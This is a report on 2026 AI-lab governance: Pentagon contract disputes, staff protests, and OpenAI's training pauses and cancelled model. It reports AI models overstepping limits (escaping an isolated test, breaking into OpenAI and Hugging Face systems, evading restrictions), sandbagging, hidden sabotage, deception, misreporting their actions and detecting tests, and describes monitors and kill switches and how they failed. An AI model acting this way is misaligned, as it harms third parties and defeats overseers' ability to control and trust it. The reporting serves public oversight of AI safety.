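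Every three to six months, Anthropic must publish a report assessing the risk from its models, including unreleased ones that pose significant additional risk. Employees with ordinary clearance can read the full text, so they can object if the public version omits something important. If Anthropic justifies going ahead largely because rivals' models are dangerous anyway, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report. This gives the Trust a direct say, which its power to appoint directors does not. Since a revision in April 2026, the Trust can also request outside reviews of these reports and approve the reviewers.

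Another revision that month clarified that Anthropic could still pause whenever it thought fit. Its staff now have more information about the risks than the old policy guaranteed, and a safer way to report breaches. But outside the two situations in which it still promises to wait, the company has no obligation to stop, whatever its tests show.

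## Staff protests over military contracts in 2026

In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the American defence secretary, told the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" into its contracts with AI companies. A company that accepted the phrase could no longer forbid legal military uses of its models. Anthropic refused and lost its Pentagon business. OpenAI signed, then announced stricter terms on surveillance three days later, after staff and customers had protested. Google signed in April and is not known to have changed its terms since, although about 1,000 employees came to oppose the deal.

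All three companies and Elon Musk's xAI had agreed in 2025 to develop military prototypes of their models, according to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026). The dispute was therefore about who would set the limits once the models ran on classified networks, where a company has little chance of seeing how soldiers and analysts use them.

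### Anthropic's refusal

Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but kept two prohibitions, according to the court opinion summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The Pentagon could not use Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare", in which a weapon selects and attacks targets without a human decision, or for "mass surveillance of Americans". Anthropic said AI was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that domestic surveillance violated fundamental rights. Its objection to autonomous weapons could therefore lapse as models improve.

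A promise to obey the law did not satisfy the company, in part because current law would probably allow mass surveillance with AI. Legal experts told Nolan that American agencies may buy people's data from commercial brokers and feed it to an AI system. No staff of analysts could read all those records, but a model could combine them into a profile of each person, which would amount to mass surveillance.

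On 24 February Hegseth gave Dario Amodei three days to accept. Amodei refused on the 26th, saying, "We cannot in good conscience accede to their request" (The American Bazaar, 2026). President Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. In March Hegseth formally declared the company a "supply chain risk", a label that lets the government exclude a supplier whose products might endanger its systems. The Pentagon gave itself up to 180 days to remove Claude.

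Hegseth had relied on two laws, so Anthropic challenged him in two courts, with opposite results. In late August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one designation and blocked Trump's government-wide ban. She found that officials had imposed penalties "based principally on Anthropic's critique of the Administration's views", according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority took seriously Hegseth's warning that an overly restricted model might shut down during an operation. Anthropic was considering asking the full court to review the decision, and no later ruling has become public. According to MeriTalk, under a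 split between the two courts Anthropic cannot get Pentagon contracts but can work for other agencies, and defence contractors may use Claude outside their Pentagon work.

Amodei made the decision himself, and there is no public record of Anthropic's staff petitioning him or threatening to resign. Employees may still have influenced him indirectly, since some had presumably joined because Anthropic promised to be careful, and might have left if he had dropped both limits under threat. The refusal probably also helped recruiting. One OpenAI employee told CNN that many colleagues "really respect" Anthropic for it. But the simplest explanation is that Amodei, who had left OpenAI after a dispute over its promises, now had the authority he had lacked there. He was also defending terms in a signed contract, which is easier than demanding new ones.

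The refusal cost Anthropic billions of dollars in lost business, by its own account. The Pentagon still had a supplier, because OpenAI agreed to a deal within hours of Trump's order.

### OpenAI's contract and its revision

Before that deal, 96 OpenAI employees had signed a letter asking their leaders to keep refusing the Pentagon's demands on surveillance and autonomous killing, according to Gizmodo. On 27 February, the day OpenAI signed, Altman said he shared Anthropic's red lines (Axios' *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight* (2026)).

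OpenAI published part of the contract the next day in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). The contract let the Pentagon use the models "for all lawful purposes", but barred the models from independently directing autonomous weapons where law or Pentagon policy required human control. It also barred the Pentagon from using them for "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. Katrina Mulligan, who ran OpenAI's national security partnerships, told critics that the company had accepted the Pentagon's wording but required the contract to specify the laws that limited surveillance (Fortune (2026)).

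OpenAI also relied on technical safeguards. It kept control of its "safety stack", which includes the filters that check what users ask a model to do, and planned to involve its own security-cleared engineers. It would run the models only in the cloud, and argued that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on board. These safeguards could stop some uses that the contract allowed, but only if OpenAI chose to enforce them against its customer.

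Customers reacted immediately. On 28 February, Americans uninstalled ChatGPT almost four times as often as the day before, according to Sensor Tower, and Claude became the most popular app in the country. At OpenAI, research scientist Aidan McLaughlin wrote publicly that he did not think the deal "was worth it". Jasmine Wang, who worked on safety, asked for independent legal advice on the deal's wording (KVIA).

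On Monday 2 March Altman told staff that OpenAI should not have rushed the announcement and that it "looked opportunistic and sloppy". He had approached Emil Michael, the Pentagon official responsible for research, to rework the contract, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). One new clause bars the Pentagon from intentionally using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans. Another extends this ban to personal information bought from companies, which closed the gap that worried the legal experts. OpenAI also said that intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency would need a new agreement to use its services.

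The change was real but limited. The words "intentionally" and "deliberate" could allow surveillance that officials call incidental, and The Intercept (2026) reported that former officials had similar doubts. The new clauses do not mention weapons. Caitlin Kalinowski, who had led hardware and robotics operations teams, resigned five days later. She wrote that surveillance without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorisation "deserved more deliberation than they got" (The Decoder (2026)). No further change to the contract has become public.

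The backlash very probably caused the revision, because on 28 February OpenAI was still saying that its contract had more guardrails than any earlier one. It is harder to separate the influence of staff from that of customers. The 96 signatures had not stopped the deal, and the new factor by Monday was that the company was losing users. But The Information reported that Altman, Mulligan and the researcher Boaz Barak were trying to calm employees, and Altman made his admission to them first. Customers probably mattered at least as much as staff. The Pentagon also gave up little in the revision, since it had always denied intending to spy on Americans.

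Outsiders still cannot see most of the contract. In September The Intercept published a version, obtained through a freedom-of-information lawsuit, that called for models with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI said this was an early draft whose wording it had rejected. A government lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation. The Pentagon also released the version that OpenAI signed on 27 February, but blacked out the whole passage under the heading where the "minimal refusal rates" wording had appeared.

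### Alex Turner's campaign at Google

Google's managers had longer to consider the question, and Alex Turner, a safety researcher at the company, spent those months trying to influence their decision. He describes the attempt in *Why I left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026). Turner thought Google would ignore another mass petition, or even 100 resignations, but that a few people who were almost impossible to replace had far more leverage. He believed that Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist and a leader of its Gemini project, might be enough on his own. In 2018 Dean had signed a pledge not to support the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons.

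Turner preferred one person to a group because managers can break up a group. If several senior researchers threatened to leave, Google could offer some of them large bonuses to stay, and the rest would then doubt that leaving would achieve anything.

In late February Turner collected about 250 signatures on a petition asking Dean to stop any deal that crossed Anthropic's two red lines. In March Dean joined other Google and OpenAI researchers in signing a legal brief in support of Anthropic. Dean had learned of the brief from Turner. The New York Times then reported that some American officials feared Google might withdraw from a contract, as it had in 2018, and that the brief had added to their concern. Turner may therefore have slowed the negotiations for some weeks.

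He also wrote a 25-page proposal so that a sympathetic executive would have something specific to demand. Under the proposal, Google would require human control over each use of force and would not let customers turn bulk data into intelligence about people who were not already under investigation. A seven-member body appointed by the chief scientist would review military contracts. Managers could overrule it, but any overruling would appear in an annual report to all AI staff. If the Pentagon insisted on "all lawful use", Google would ask for the legal memoranda showing why each planned use was lawful.

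When Turner and Dean had lunch on 17 March, Dean did not take up the idea of leading the review body. Turner sent the proposal to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate it. Turner says they never did. He inferred, mainly from how weak the final contract was, that Dean had never threatened to leave, and he deliberately left out what people told him in private. If he is right, nobody tested his theory of leverage, because Dean was the one person whose exit might have moved Google.

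### What Google signed

On 27 April more than 600 Google employees, including over 20 directors and vice presidents, sent Sundar Pichai a letter asking him to refuse classified military work (AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026)). They argued that Google could not monitor its models on an isolated classified network, so it would have to take the Pentagon's word that nobody was misusing them. Google signed the contract the same day, according to The Decoder. The letter had about 1,000 signatures by early May.

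The table compares the published or reported terms of the two contracts.

| Subject | OpenAI, 27 February | OpenAI, revised 2 March | Google, April |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted use | All lawful purposes | Unchanged | Any lawful government purpose |
| Surveillance of Americans | No "unconstrained monitoring" of private information | No intentional surveillance, including with bought data | "Should not be used for" mass surveillance |
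| Autonomous weapons | Models may not direct them where law or policy requires human control | Unchanged | "Should not be used for" them without appropriate human oversight |
| Safety filters | OpenAI controls them | Unchanged | Google must help adjust them at the government's request |

Lawyers who read Google's terms concluded that the stated limits are not binding. Under a binding clause, a party "shall not" do something, and the other party can end the contract or sue if it does. Google and the Pentagon instead agreed that the system "is not intended for, and should not be used for" the two purposes, which states an opinion but creates no duty. The contract also denies Google any right to control or veto lawful operational decisions. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research institute, told Nolan that if a technical safeguard blocked something lawful, Google would have to remove it.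 He thought OpenAI's contract gave a real guarantee against some kinds of mass surveillance, but cautioned that OpenAI had published less of its text and that other passages might weaken the guarantee.

Turner also considered the contract a safety problem, even if every order the military gave was legal, because of the risk of losing control of a model. Developers look for deception by reading a model's "chain of thought", the reasoning it writes out before answering. Google's staff cannot do this on an isolated military network, and Turner expected that the military would not have people trained to do it either. A model pursuing aims of its own would therefore be weakly supervised in a place with access to powerful systems.

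### The case for the contracts

OpenAI argued that the American military needs strong models because its potential adversaries are adopting AI too. It also hoped to calm the dispute between the Pentagon and the industry, and asked the government to offer every AI company the same terms. Altman warned staff that a rival such as xAI might tell the Pentagon "we'll do whatever you want" (Tom's Guide's *Leaked transcript*). On this view, signing with some safeguards does more good than refusing and leaving the work to a competitor without any.

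Google's leaders made a similar case. Managers told staff that the company "proudly" works with the military, and that providing its commercial models on standard industry terms was a responsible way to support national security. Hassabis said in an interview that the world had become more dangerous and that nobody could take the success of democratic values for granted. He said Google's principle was that benefits must substantially outweigh the risk of harm. Turner objected that Google cannot weigh harms it is not allowed to know about.

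Pentagon officials argued that laws and elected leaders should decide how a country defends itself, and that commanders could not depend on a supplier that might withdraw its product because of its "ideological" views (Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026)). Even some critics of military AI share part of this concern. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI engineer now at the AI Now Institute, told The Intercept it was worrying that private companies had the power to make wartime decisions that belong to states.

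This is a serious argument against letting a company direct military policy, but a weaker one against letting a company choose what it sells. The Pentagon declined Anthropic's terms and hired someone else, and it could have done so without also trying to stop contractors from dealing with Anthropic. The argument also depends on the law already covering what the technology can do. As long as agencies can legally buy the data for mass surveillance, "any lawful use" lets the officials who would carry out the surveillance decide whether to do it.

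### Why protest achieved less than in 2018

In 2026 Google employees used much the same tactics that had ended the Maven contract in 2018, but this time they failed. Two months earlier, pressure had led OpenAI to revise a contract, so its case helps to test the usual explanations for the failure at Google.

Competition may explain why Google did not walk away, since OpenAI and xAI had already accepted the Pentagon's wording, but it does not explain why Google's terms were weaker than OpenAI's. Competition had not kept Google on Maven in 2018, when Microsoft and Amazon were also working on it. OpenAI had a willing competitor in xAI and still asked for better terms. If anything, OpenAI's contract should have helped Google, which could have asked for the same surveillance clause without demanding anything new.

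Layoffs and automation may have made staff easier to ignore in much of Google, but that explanation doesn't fit DeepMind well. Steinhorn (2026), in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*, reports that DeepMind has had no layoffs in years because it worries about losing researchers. OpenAI's researchers were also in demand, and their managers did listen. The people at DeepMind with the most leverage seem to have been reluctant to use it, since Turner knew of only one other person who left over the deal, René Mayrhofer, a director of Android security.

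Fear of the government is a stronger explanation, but it explains why nobody copied Anthropic's refusal better than it explains why Google failed to get a binding clause. By April Google had seen what happened to Anthropic, and it had more to lose, including a share of a $9 billion Pentagon cloud contract and several competition cases. But Hegseth had already threatened Anthropic when Altman asked for new terms, and the Pentagon agreed to them. Altman had better timing, because the Pentagon had just broken with Anthropic and badly needed OpenAI's deal to survive. By late April it had other suppliers and could do without Google.

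Organising had also become harder since Google closed many of its internal forums. The company never announced the deal to staff, and one DeepMind researcher told Nolan that some colleagues had not heard of the letter. The letter got about a quarter as many signatures as the one in 2018, although the workforce had grown since then. OpenAI announced its deal publicly, employees criticised it under their own names, and Altman answered questions at a staff meeting. The difficulty of organising at Google therefore fits the difference between the two companies well, although Turner's 250 signatures in a day or two show that DeepMind's staff could still organise quickly.

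Two other differences probably mattered as much. OpenAI was losing customers within a day, and those customers had an obvious alternative in Claude. Google's deal became public through a leak after the Pentagon story had lost its novelty, and no boycott on that scale followed. A new clause could also partly satisfy OpenAI's critics, while the letter at Google called for the company to refuse all classified work. Turner signed the letter but disagreed with the limit it proposed. His own proposal asked for less, but no executive is known to have pressed for it.

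### Resignations and a union drive since May

In May, members of the Communication Workers Union at DeepMind voted 98% in favor of seeking recognition, aiming to end the American and Israeli militaries' use of Google's AI (Fortune, 2026). Only union members voted, so the result is weak evidence of what other staff think.

Talks with managers about voluntary recognition failed. On 12 November that union and another, Unite, asked the Central Arbitration Committee, a British government body, to order a ballot, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026). Google DeepMind said it had acted in good faith and respected employees' right to decide. Steinhorn reported on 1 December that a vote was coming soon and a majority would let the union negotiate for about 1,200 people in London.

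Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who had worked on power grids, also resigned in October over Google's contracts with the Pentagon and Israel. In a letter, she told colleagues to "stay human" (Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*). She also published her employment agreement, which barred her for life from disparaging DeepMind. Steinhorn, whose sources are Liguori and the union's organisers, writes that the company now plans to amend such clauses in existing employment contracts. If it does, Liguori will have won a change similar to the one OpenAI's former employees won in 2024, although she resigned over the military contracts.

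The organisers want a right to refuse work on ethical grounds, especially on technology for automated killing or surveillance. Refusals could make a contract harder to staff, though they would not cancel it, and a union agreement is more difficult to withdraw than a statement of principles. DeepMind's lawyers argue that a recognised union may negotiate only over matters such as hours and holiday pay. If they are right, employees could win the ballot and still have no formal say over whom Google supplies. They would then have to rely on the threat of a strike. Liguori thinks the company could not withstand a strike but says one is not close.

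## Training pauses and a cancelled model, July to November 2026

Between July and November 2026, OpenAI twice paused training on its most capable models and cancelled one model, GPT-6.1 Astra, shortly before its planned launch. These decisions followed a break-in by OpenAI's own AI agents and a series of bad results reported by the people who tested and monitored its models. No petition or mass resignation is known to have forced the decisions.

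### Failures that the tests missed

On 20 July OpenAI disclosed that it had suspended its staff's access to an experimental model built to work alone for very long periods. The suspension probably began in June or earlier, since some staff had already been using the model again for several weeks by 20 July. The model had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry, but it had also misbehaved in ways that the company's tests had not caught, according to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026).

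Earlier models usually stopped when they met a security restriction, but this one often kept trying to get around it. In one exercise, staff told it to post its results only on Slack, the company's messaging service. The model instead followed the exercise's general instructions to publish results on a public website, and got past restrictions meant to stop it. OpenAI's checks assessed each action separately, so they could miss a series of harmless-looking steps that led to something no one would have approved.

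During the suspension, researchers turned these failures into new tests and trained the model to remember its instructions for longer. They also added a monitor that follows a whole session and can pause it. When they replayed some of the earlier sessions, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behaviour, and OpenAI judged what the safeguards missed to be minor.

A far more serious failure came in early July, when OpenAI's models, during an internal test of hacking ability, escaped an environment that was supposed to keep them off the internet. They broke into part of OpenAI's research systems and into the systems of Hugging Face. The model mainly responsible was a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, about the size of its existing GPT-5.6 Sol, according to a report by Japan's 日本時事新聞, *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). OpenAI, which called the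 incident a "warning shot", began its security response on 5 July and investigated with the security company CrowdStrike. METR and another research organisation, Redwood Research, published their own findings.

It was unclear whether OpenAI's safety framework now required the company to stop anything. AI safety experts told Fortune (2026) in July that the company might already have crossed its own red lines. But the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity required a model to exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels", and one expert was not sure the flaws used against Hugging Face were severe enough. OpenAI's spokesperson called the incident unprecedented and promised a technical report after a review overseen by the board's Safety and Security Committee.

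### The August slowdown

Immediately after the break-in, OpenAI stopped running frontier models on its research computers wherever the models could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. Engineers examined each job before letting it resume. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, disclosed that the company had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its newest models intended for release and was still holding back its largest planned run. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that the company had moved resources to safety work. OpenAI did not announce any pause in pretraining, the earlier stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text.

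Meanwhile, staff were testing Astra, a more capable model that had played no part in the break-in. On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "Critical" hacking ability in Astra. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) explains that a model is Critical if, without human help, it can either find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and turn them into working attacks, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack when given only a general goal. OpenAI paused all work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security standards. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company's framework required it to slow down. OpenAI treated the uncertain result as a reason for caution, as Anthropic had with Claude Opus 4 in 2025.

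OpenAI gave slightly different explanations for the two-week pause. Fortune (2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI described the new safeguards as "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically" and also cited Astra's test results. Three weeks later, Fortune (2026) wrote that OpenAI said it had paused training in response to the break-in, and that Astra's results had led to further restrictions. The dates support the second explanation. On 18 August OpenAI wrote about the pause as if it were over. If so, it began no later than 4 August, a few days before the company reached its conclusion about Astra. The break-in therefore probably caused the pause in reinforcement learning, while the written threshold caused the restrictions on Astra.

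OpenAI also began to monitor far more of its research. Before the break-in, it had concentrated on the uses it considered riskiest. Afterwards, it required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and testing in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol used tools. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every step and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. If these find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they alert the safety, security and research teams. Staff on duty are then expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, which gives them the authority to stop a training run when they are unsure.

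OpenAI estimated that the monitoring needs roughly 20% as much compute as the monitored models use for inference, which is running a model to produce answers or actions. If those models occupy 100 chips, monitoring them takes about 20 more. OpenAI said it would not pass the cost of this extra compute on to customers, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. This figure is unrelated to the 20% of its compute that OpenAI pledged in 2023.

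### The release of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI restarted the large training run on 28 August but continued to hold back some smaller ones. On 1 September it confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical level. In tests led by experts, the model had found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and combined them into working attacks. OpenAI said it had delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened its safeguards. It had not published an earlier launch date, so outsiders cannot tell how long the delay kept customers waiting.

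GPT-6 Astra went on sale on 3 September, but at first only a small group of testers could use its most advanced hacking abilities. The evidence for releasing it was mixed. Researchers had based a test on the Hugging Face incident, giving models very hard tasks and the chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried this in 56% of cases, and Astra never did. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra also received about half as many warnings for serious misbehaviour, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026).

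But Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. It had more control over the reasoning it wrote out before acting, and it was less likely to incriminate itself there. When researchers told it to evade their monitors, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being caught, and it sometimes carried out sabotage unnoticed. This weakens the result from the coding tasks, because if the warnings depended partly on what the model wrote, some of the drop might only show that Astra revealed less. The 56% comparison is better evidence because it concerns what the models did, although a model can learn to avoid one kind of cheating and still find another.

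OpenAI disclosed these weaknesses on the day of the release and argued that Astra was still less likely than its predecessor to break security rules. No employee is publicly known to have opposed the launch.

### The pause of 20 September

On 20 September, an agent working on a training task found a gap in its isolation and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began checking three minutes later. But staff took about two and a half hours to stop the job, while OpenAI's August rules allowed only 30 minutes to dismiss a serious alarm. Staff either did not treat the alarm as serious or did not follow the rule.

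OpenAI then paused training and testing of its most capable models until 1 October and added two independent layers of protection. It had recently disclosed that its agents had entered government websites without authorisation. The company said it would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*).

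The agent had apparently harmed no one, yet the pause lasted almost as long as the one after the break-in at Hugging Face. Over the summer, OpenAI's managers had evidently become more willing to stop work. But the two pauses together lasted less than a month, and neither covered all of the company's research.

### Why OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra

Training was still suspended when the Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September that OpenAI had cancelled its next model, which the company confirmed the same day. The model, GPT-6.1 Astra, was due in October in ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding tool Codex, and could handle more complicated tasks with less help from people, according to The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026).

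Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, reported that it had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations. One measured whether the model stayed within what the user had authorised, and the other measured whether it reported its own actions accurately. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, adds that Jain said the model was highly deceptive and willing to go beyond the original request without checking back.

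Each fault makes the other more dangerous. Suppose a user asks an agent to repair a program, and the repair requires access to an account the user never mentioned. An agent that oversteps might use it anyway. If the agent reports this truthfully, the user can undo the damage and set clearer limits. If it misreports what it did, the user may never find out.

Jain attributed part of the problem to GPT-6.1 Astra's increased persistence in finishing tasks, which OpenAI had to balance against unauthorised behaviour. The company had faced the same difficulty with the long-running model earlier in the year. It could not simply train the model not to persist, because persistence is a large part of what customers pay for in an agent.

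It is unclear how much of the decision was Jain's. She explained it publicly and ran the department responsible for such tests, but OpenAI's framework leaves the final decision to the chief executive or someone he designates. The company has not said whether Jain recommended cancelling the model, whether anyone argued for releasing it, or what score would have been good enough.

OpenAI would nevertheless almost certainly not have abandoned the model without the testers' results. It had planned to launch the model the following month, and no other reason for the decision has come to light. GPT-6.1 Astra is the first model that OpenAI is publicly known to have withheld because of problems such as deception, which it had promised to take more seriously after the flattering GPT-4o update of 2025. This time the testers had measurements showing that the new model did worse than the old one, which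 were much harder to dismiss than an impression.

A written rule may also have supported them. When OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra as Critical, it said a model with such hacking ability needed safeguards against its own unauthorised actions as well as against criminal use. GPT-6.1 Astra was presumably at least as capable, so a tendency to exceed its instructions would have counted directly against its release, even though the framework's thresholds are based on dangerous abilities rather than honesty.

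Cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra cost OpenAI less than it appeared to. The company had launched GPT-6 Astra less than four weeks earlier and two smaller models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, the week before (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). Demand for Astra was so heavy that OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*), so it did not urgently need another model to attract them. Businesses might also have been reluctant to give an agent access to their accounts if it exceeded its instructions and misreported what it had done.

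News reports differed over whether OpenAI had delayed the model or cancelled it. The company released two other models in the 6.1 series, Sol and Terra, but never released GPT-6.1 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November, so customers waited only one or two months longer than planned for an improved Astra. Whether the testers achieved more than a delay depends on how OpenAI corrected the faults. Fazl Barez, who leads an AI governance programme at Oxford, warned in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* that training a model to do better on the tests where a problem appeared "does not necessarily address the underlying issue". OpenAI would need to show that the improvement also holds in situations its researchers did not test.

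### The rules of November

On 18 November OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which combined the summer's emergency measures into standing rules. The rules divide a model's life into three stages, and a model can move to the next stage only after a safety review of the model and its safeguards. The table is based on 日本時事新聞's account.

| Stage | How people use the model | Main protections |
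|---|---|---|
| Research | Researchers train and test it in isolation from the internet | Isolation and monitoring |
| Internal use | Staff use it for real work, with access to the internet, Slack and OpenAI's source code | Alignment, automatic filters and monitoring |
| Public release | Individuals and organisations use it widely | Alignment, automatic filters and later investigation of misuse |

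The review before internal use may be the most important change. The model that broke into Hugging Face was never going to be released, so a rule that applied only to releases could not have stopped it. OpenAI now admits that it cannot yet rely on alignment alone to prevent harm during research. Models at that stage have not finished their safety training, and researchers sometimes run them on a larger scale than any customer would. For example, OpenAI set 10,000 agents to work together on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics.

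The rules also require safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular purpose. In September OpenAI had called them an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged it would be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as they are in aviation or nuclear power. If the company enforces the requirement, testers will be in a stronger position, because researchers who want to continue a training run will have to produce evidence that it is safe. A tester will then be able to challenge the run by finding a flaw in their argument, without having to prove that the model is dangerous.

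For emergencies, OpenAI built a central system called Control Room, which can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. It works even if a researcher's own program has no way of stopping, and it also cuts off frontier research models if Control Room fails. But a fast switch would not have helped much on 20 September, when most of the delay came before anyone gave the order. Another of the new rules addresses that delay more directly by stopping jobs automatically if the monitors detect that a model has reached the internet.

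Employees also gained a modest right: any of them may propose that OpenAI publish an incident, and the Safety Advisory Group decides if people disagree. This falls short of the independent channel that the right-to-warn letter called for in 2024, because the chief executive appoints the group's members. OpenAI had also dismissed safety researchers who had worked on the Hugging Face incident a month before, which may have made others hesitate to use the right.

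### Anthropic's change of position

Anthropic did not follow OpenAI in August and, according to The Next Web, said it did not need to slow down. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), a news article republished by the Office of Rep. Lieu, noted that Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had all recently disclosed security incidents involving their AI systems. But by 30 November, Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models on safety grounds.

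Both positions may have been reasonable when Anthropic took them. OpenAI had more to fix in August, because it had left some of its training runs unmonitored, and Anthropic's models presumably became more capable over the autumn. A less generous explanation is that Anthropic saw no need for restraint while only its competitor was in trouble. Stopping releases protects the public from misuse of a model but does little about what the model might do inside the company, so a pause like Anthropic's would not have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face.

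### Who caused the slowdown?

The break-in was probably the main cause of OpenAI's August pause and its strict isolation rules. It showed that a model could do serious damage before release, and the victim was a well-known company that was unlikely to keep quiet. Safety staff did not need to persuade managers that such a thing was possible. They probably influenced what OpenAI did next, since they designed the monitoring and the tests, but after breaking into another company's computers, OpenAI would have had to tighten its security whatever its staff believed.

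OpenAI's executives supported the changes, at least in public. Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, spoke of an "incredible feeling of urgency", according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. Amelia Glaese, a vice president of research, said the company had set requirements for safe development that varied with the level of risk. No executive is known to have resisted. In most earlier disputes at OpenAI, by contrast, safety-minded staff wanted something that their managers did not.

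Politicians had some influence, but it is difficult to measure. By 10 August members of Congress were stepping up work on an "AI Kill Switch" bill, and a company facing such a law has good reason to show that it can already stop its own models. The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra became public a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump and Altman was to speak at OpenAI's developer conference. The timing was convenient for a company that wanted to look responsible. But a newspaper broke the story before OpenAI announced anything, and the launch was only weeks away, so the company would have had to explain itself soon anyway.

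Public alarm came too late to explain the August decisions. The warnings Siddiqui describes, from former researchers, spread widely in September, when Altman was also discussing a joint slowdown with rival companies. They may well have made it easier to cancel a model later that month. A company that released an agent known to deceive people, just after former insiders had warned about that sort of danger, would have struggled to defend itself if anything went wrong.

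The safety staff's influence is therefore clearest with GPT-6.1 Astra. Without their tests, OpenAI would very probably have launched the model in October, because no one outside the company could have known about its faults. A year earlier, their results might not have been enough to stop the launch. But after the break-in, executives had recently seen the damage an agent can do when it ignores its limits, and they had already promised to hold such models to a higher standard.

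OpenAI has not disclosed several facts that would help settle the question: who first proposed either pause, what the Safety Advisory Group recommended, and whether the Safety and Security Committee used its power to halt a release. Andrea Baronchelli, who studies complex systems at City St George's, University of London, approved of the cancellation. He said in the Science Media Centre's collection that a carmaker would not be allowed to sell a vehicle whose brakes sometimes failed. But he pointed out that the published information does not show how likely GPT-6.1 Astra was to cause harm.

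Other experts objected that OpenAI was still supervising itself. Barez was glad that a company had been willing to stop a release, but he wanted independent oversight and a way to find out how such decisions are made. Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield was more sceptical, saying that "the more AI companies talk about slowing down, the less change we see", and called for enforceable limits set by governments. The sceptics are right that OpenAI can rewrite most of the November rules whenever it likes. But by the time it published those rules, OpenAI had already lost weeks of training to the pauses and cancelled a finished model.

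## Resignations, dismissals and the dispute over staying inside, September to December 2026

While OpenAI was pausing training and deciding what to do about GPT-6.1 Astra, several safety-minded employees left OpenAI and Anthropic. One of them, Jacob Coxon, drew worldwide attention by warning that both companies were endangering humanity. Three weeks later OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, two of whom had investigated the break-in at Hugging Face. These departures revived a dispute about whether people who fear AI should work for the companies that build it.

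### Coxon's resignation and Hubinger's reply

Coxon had spent three years as a researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic and was little known outside them. On 8 September he announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. He wrote that AI companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). Self-improving AI would do the research needed to build its own successors, perhaps too fast for people to supervise.

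Coxon quit because models were becoming harder to monitor while the pressure to win kept growing, according to Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026). He said models now routinely detected when researchers were testing them. This undermines the tests, because a model may behave well only when it detects that it is being tested. The Hugging Face break-in also contributed to his decision, Huo reported.

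Coxon's post had more than 150 million views within two days, according to Forlini (2026), who complained that Coxon had not told people what to do about the danger. He did urge his colleagues to rethink their work. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, pointed out that the warning was not new. Jan Leike and Daniel Kokotajlo had criticised OpenAI on similar grounds when they left in 2024.

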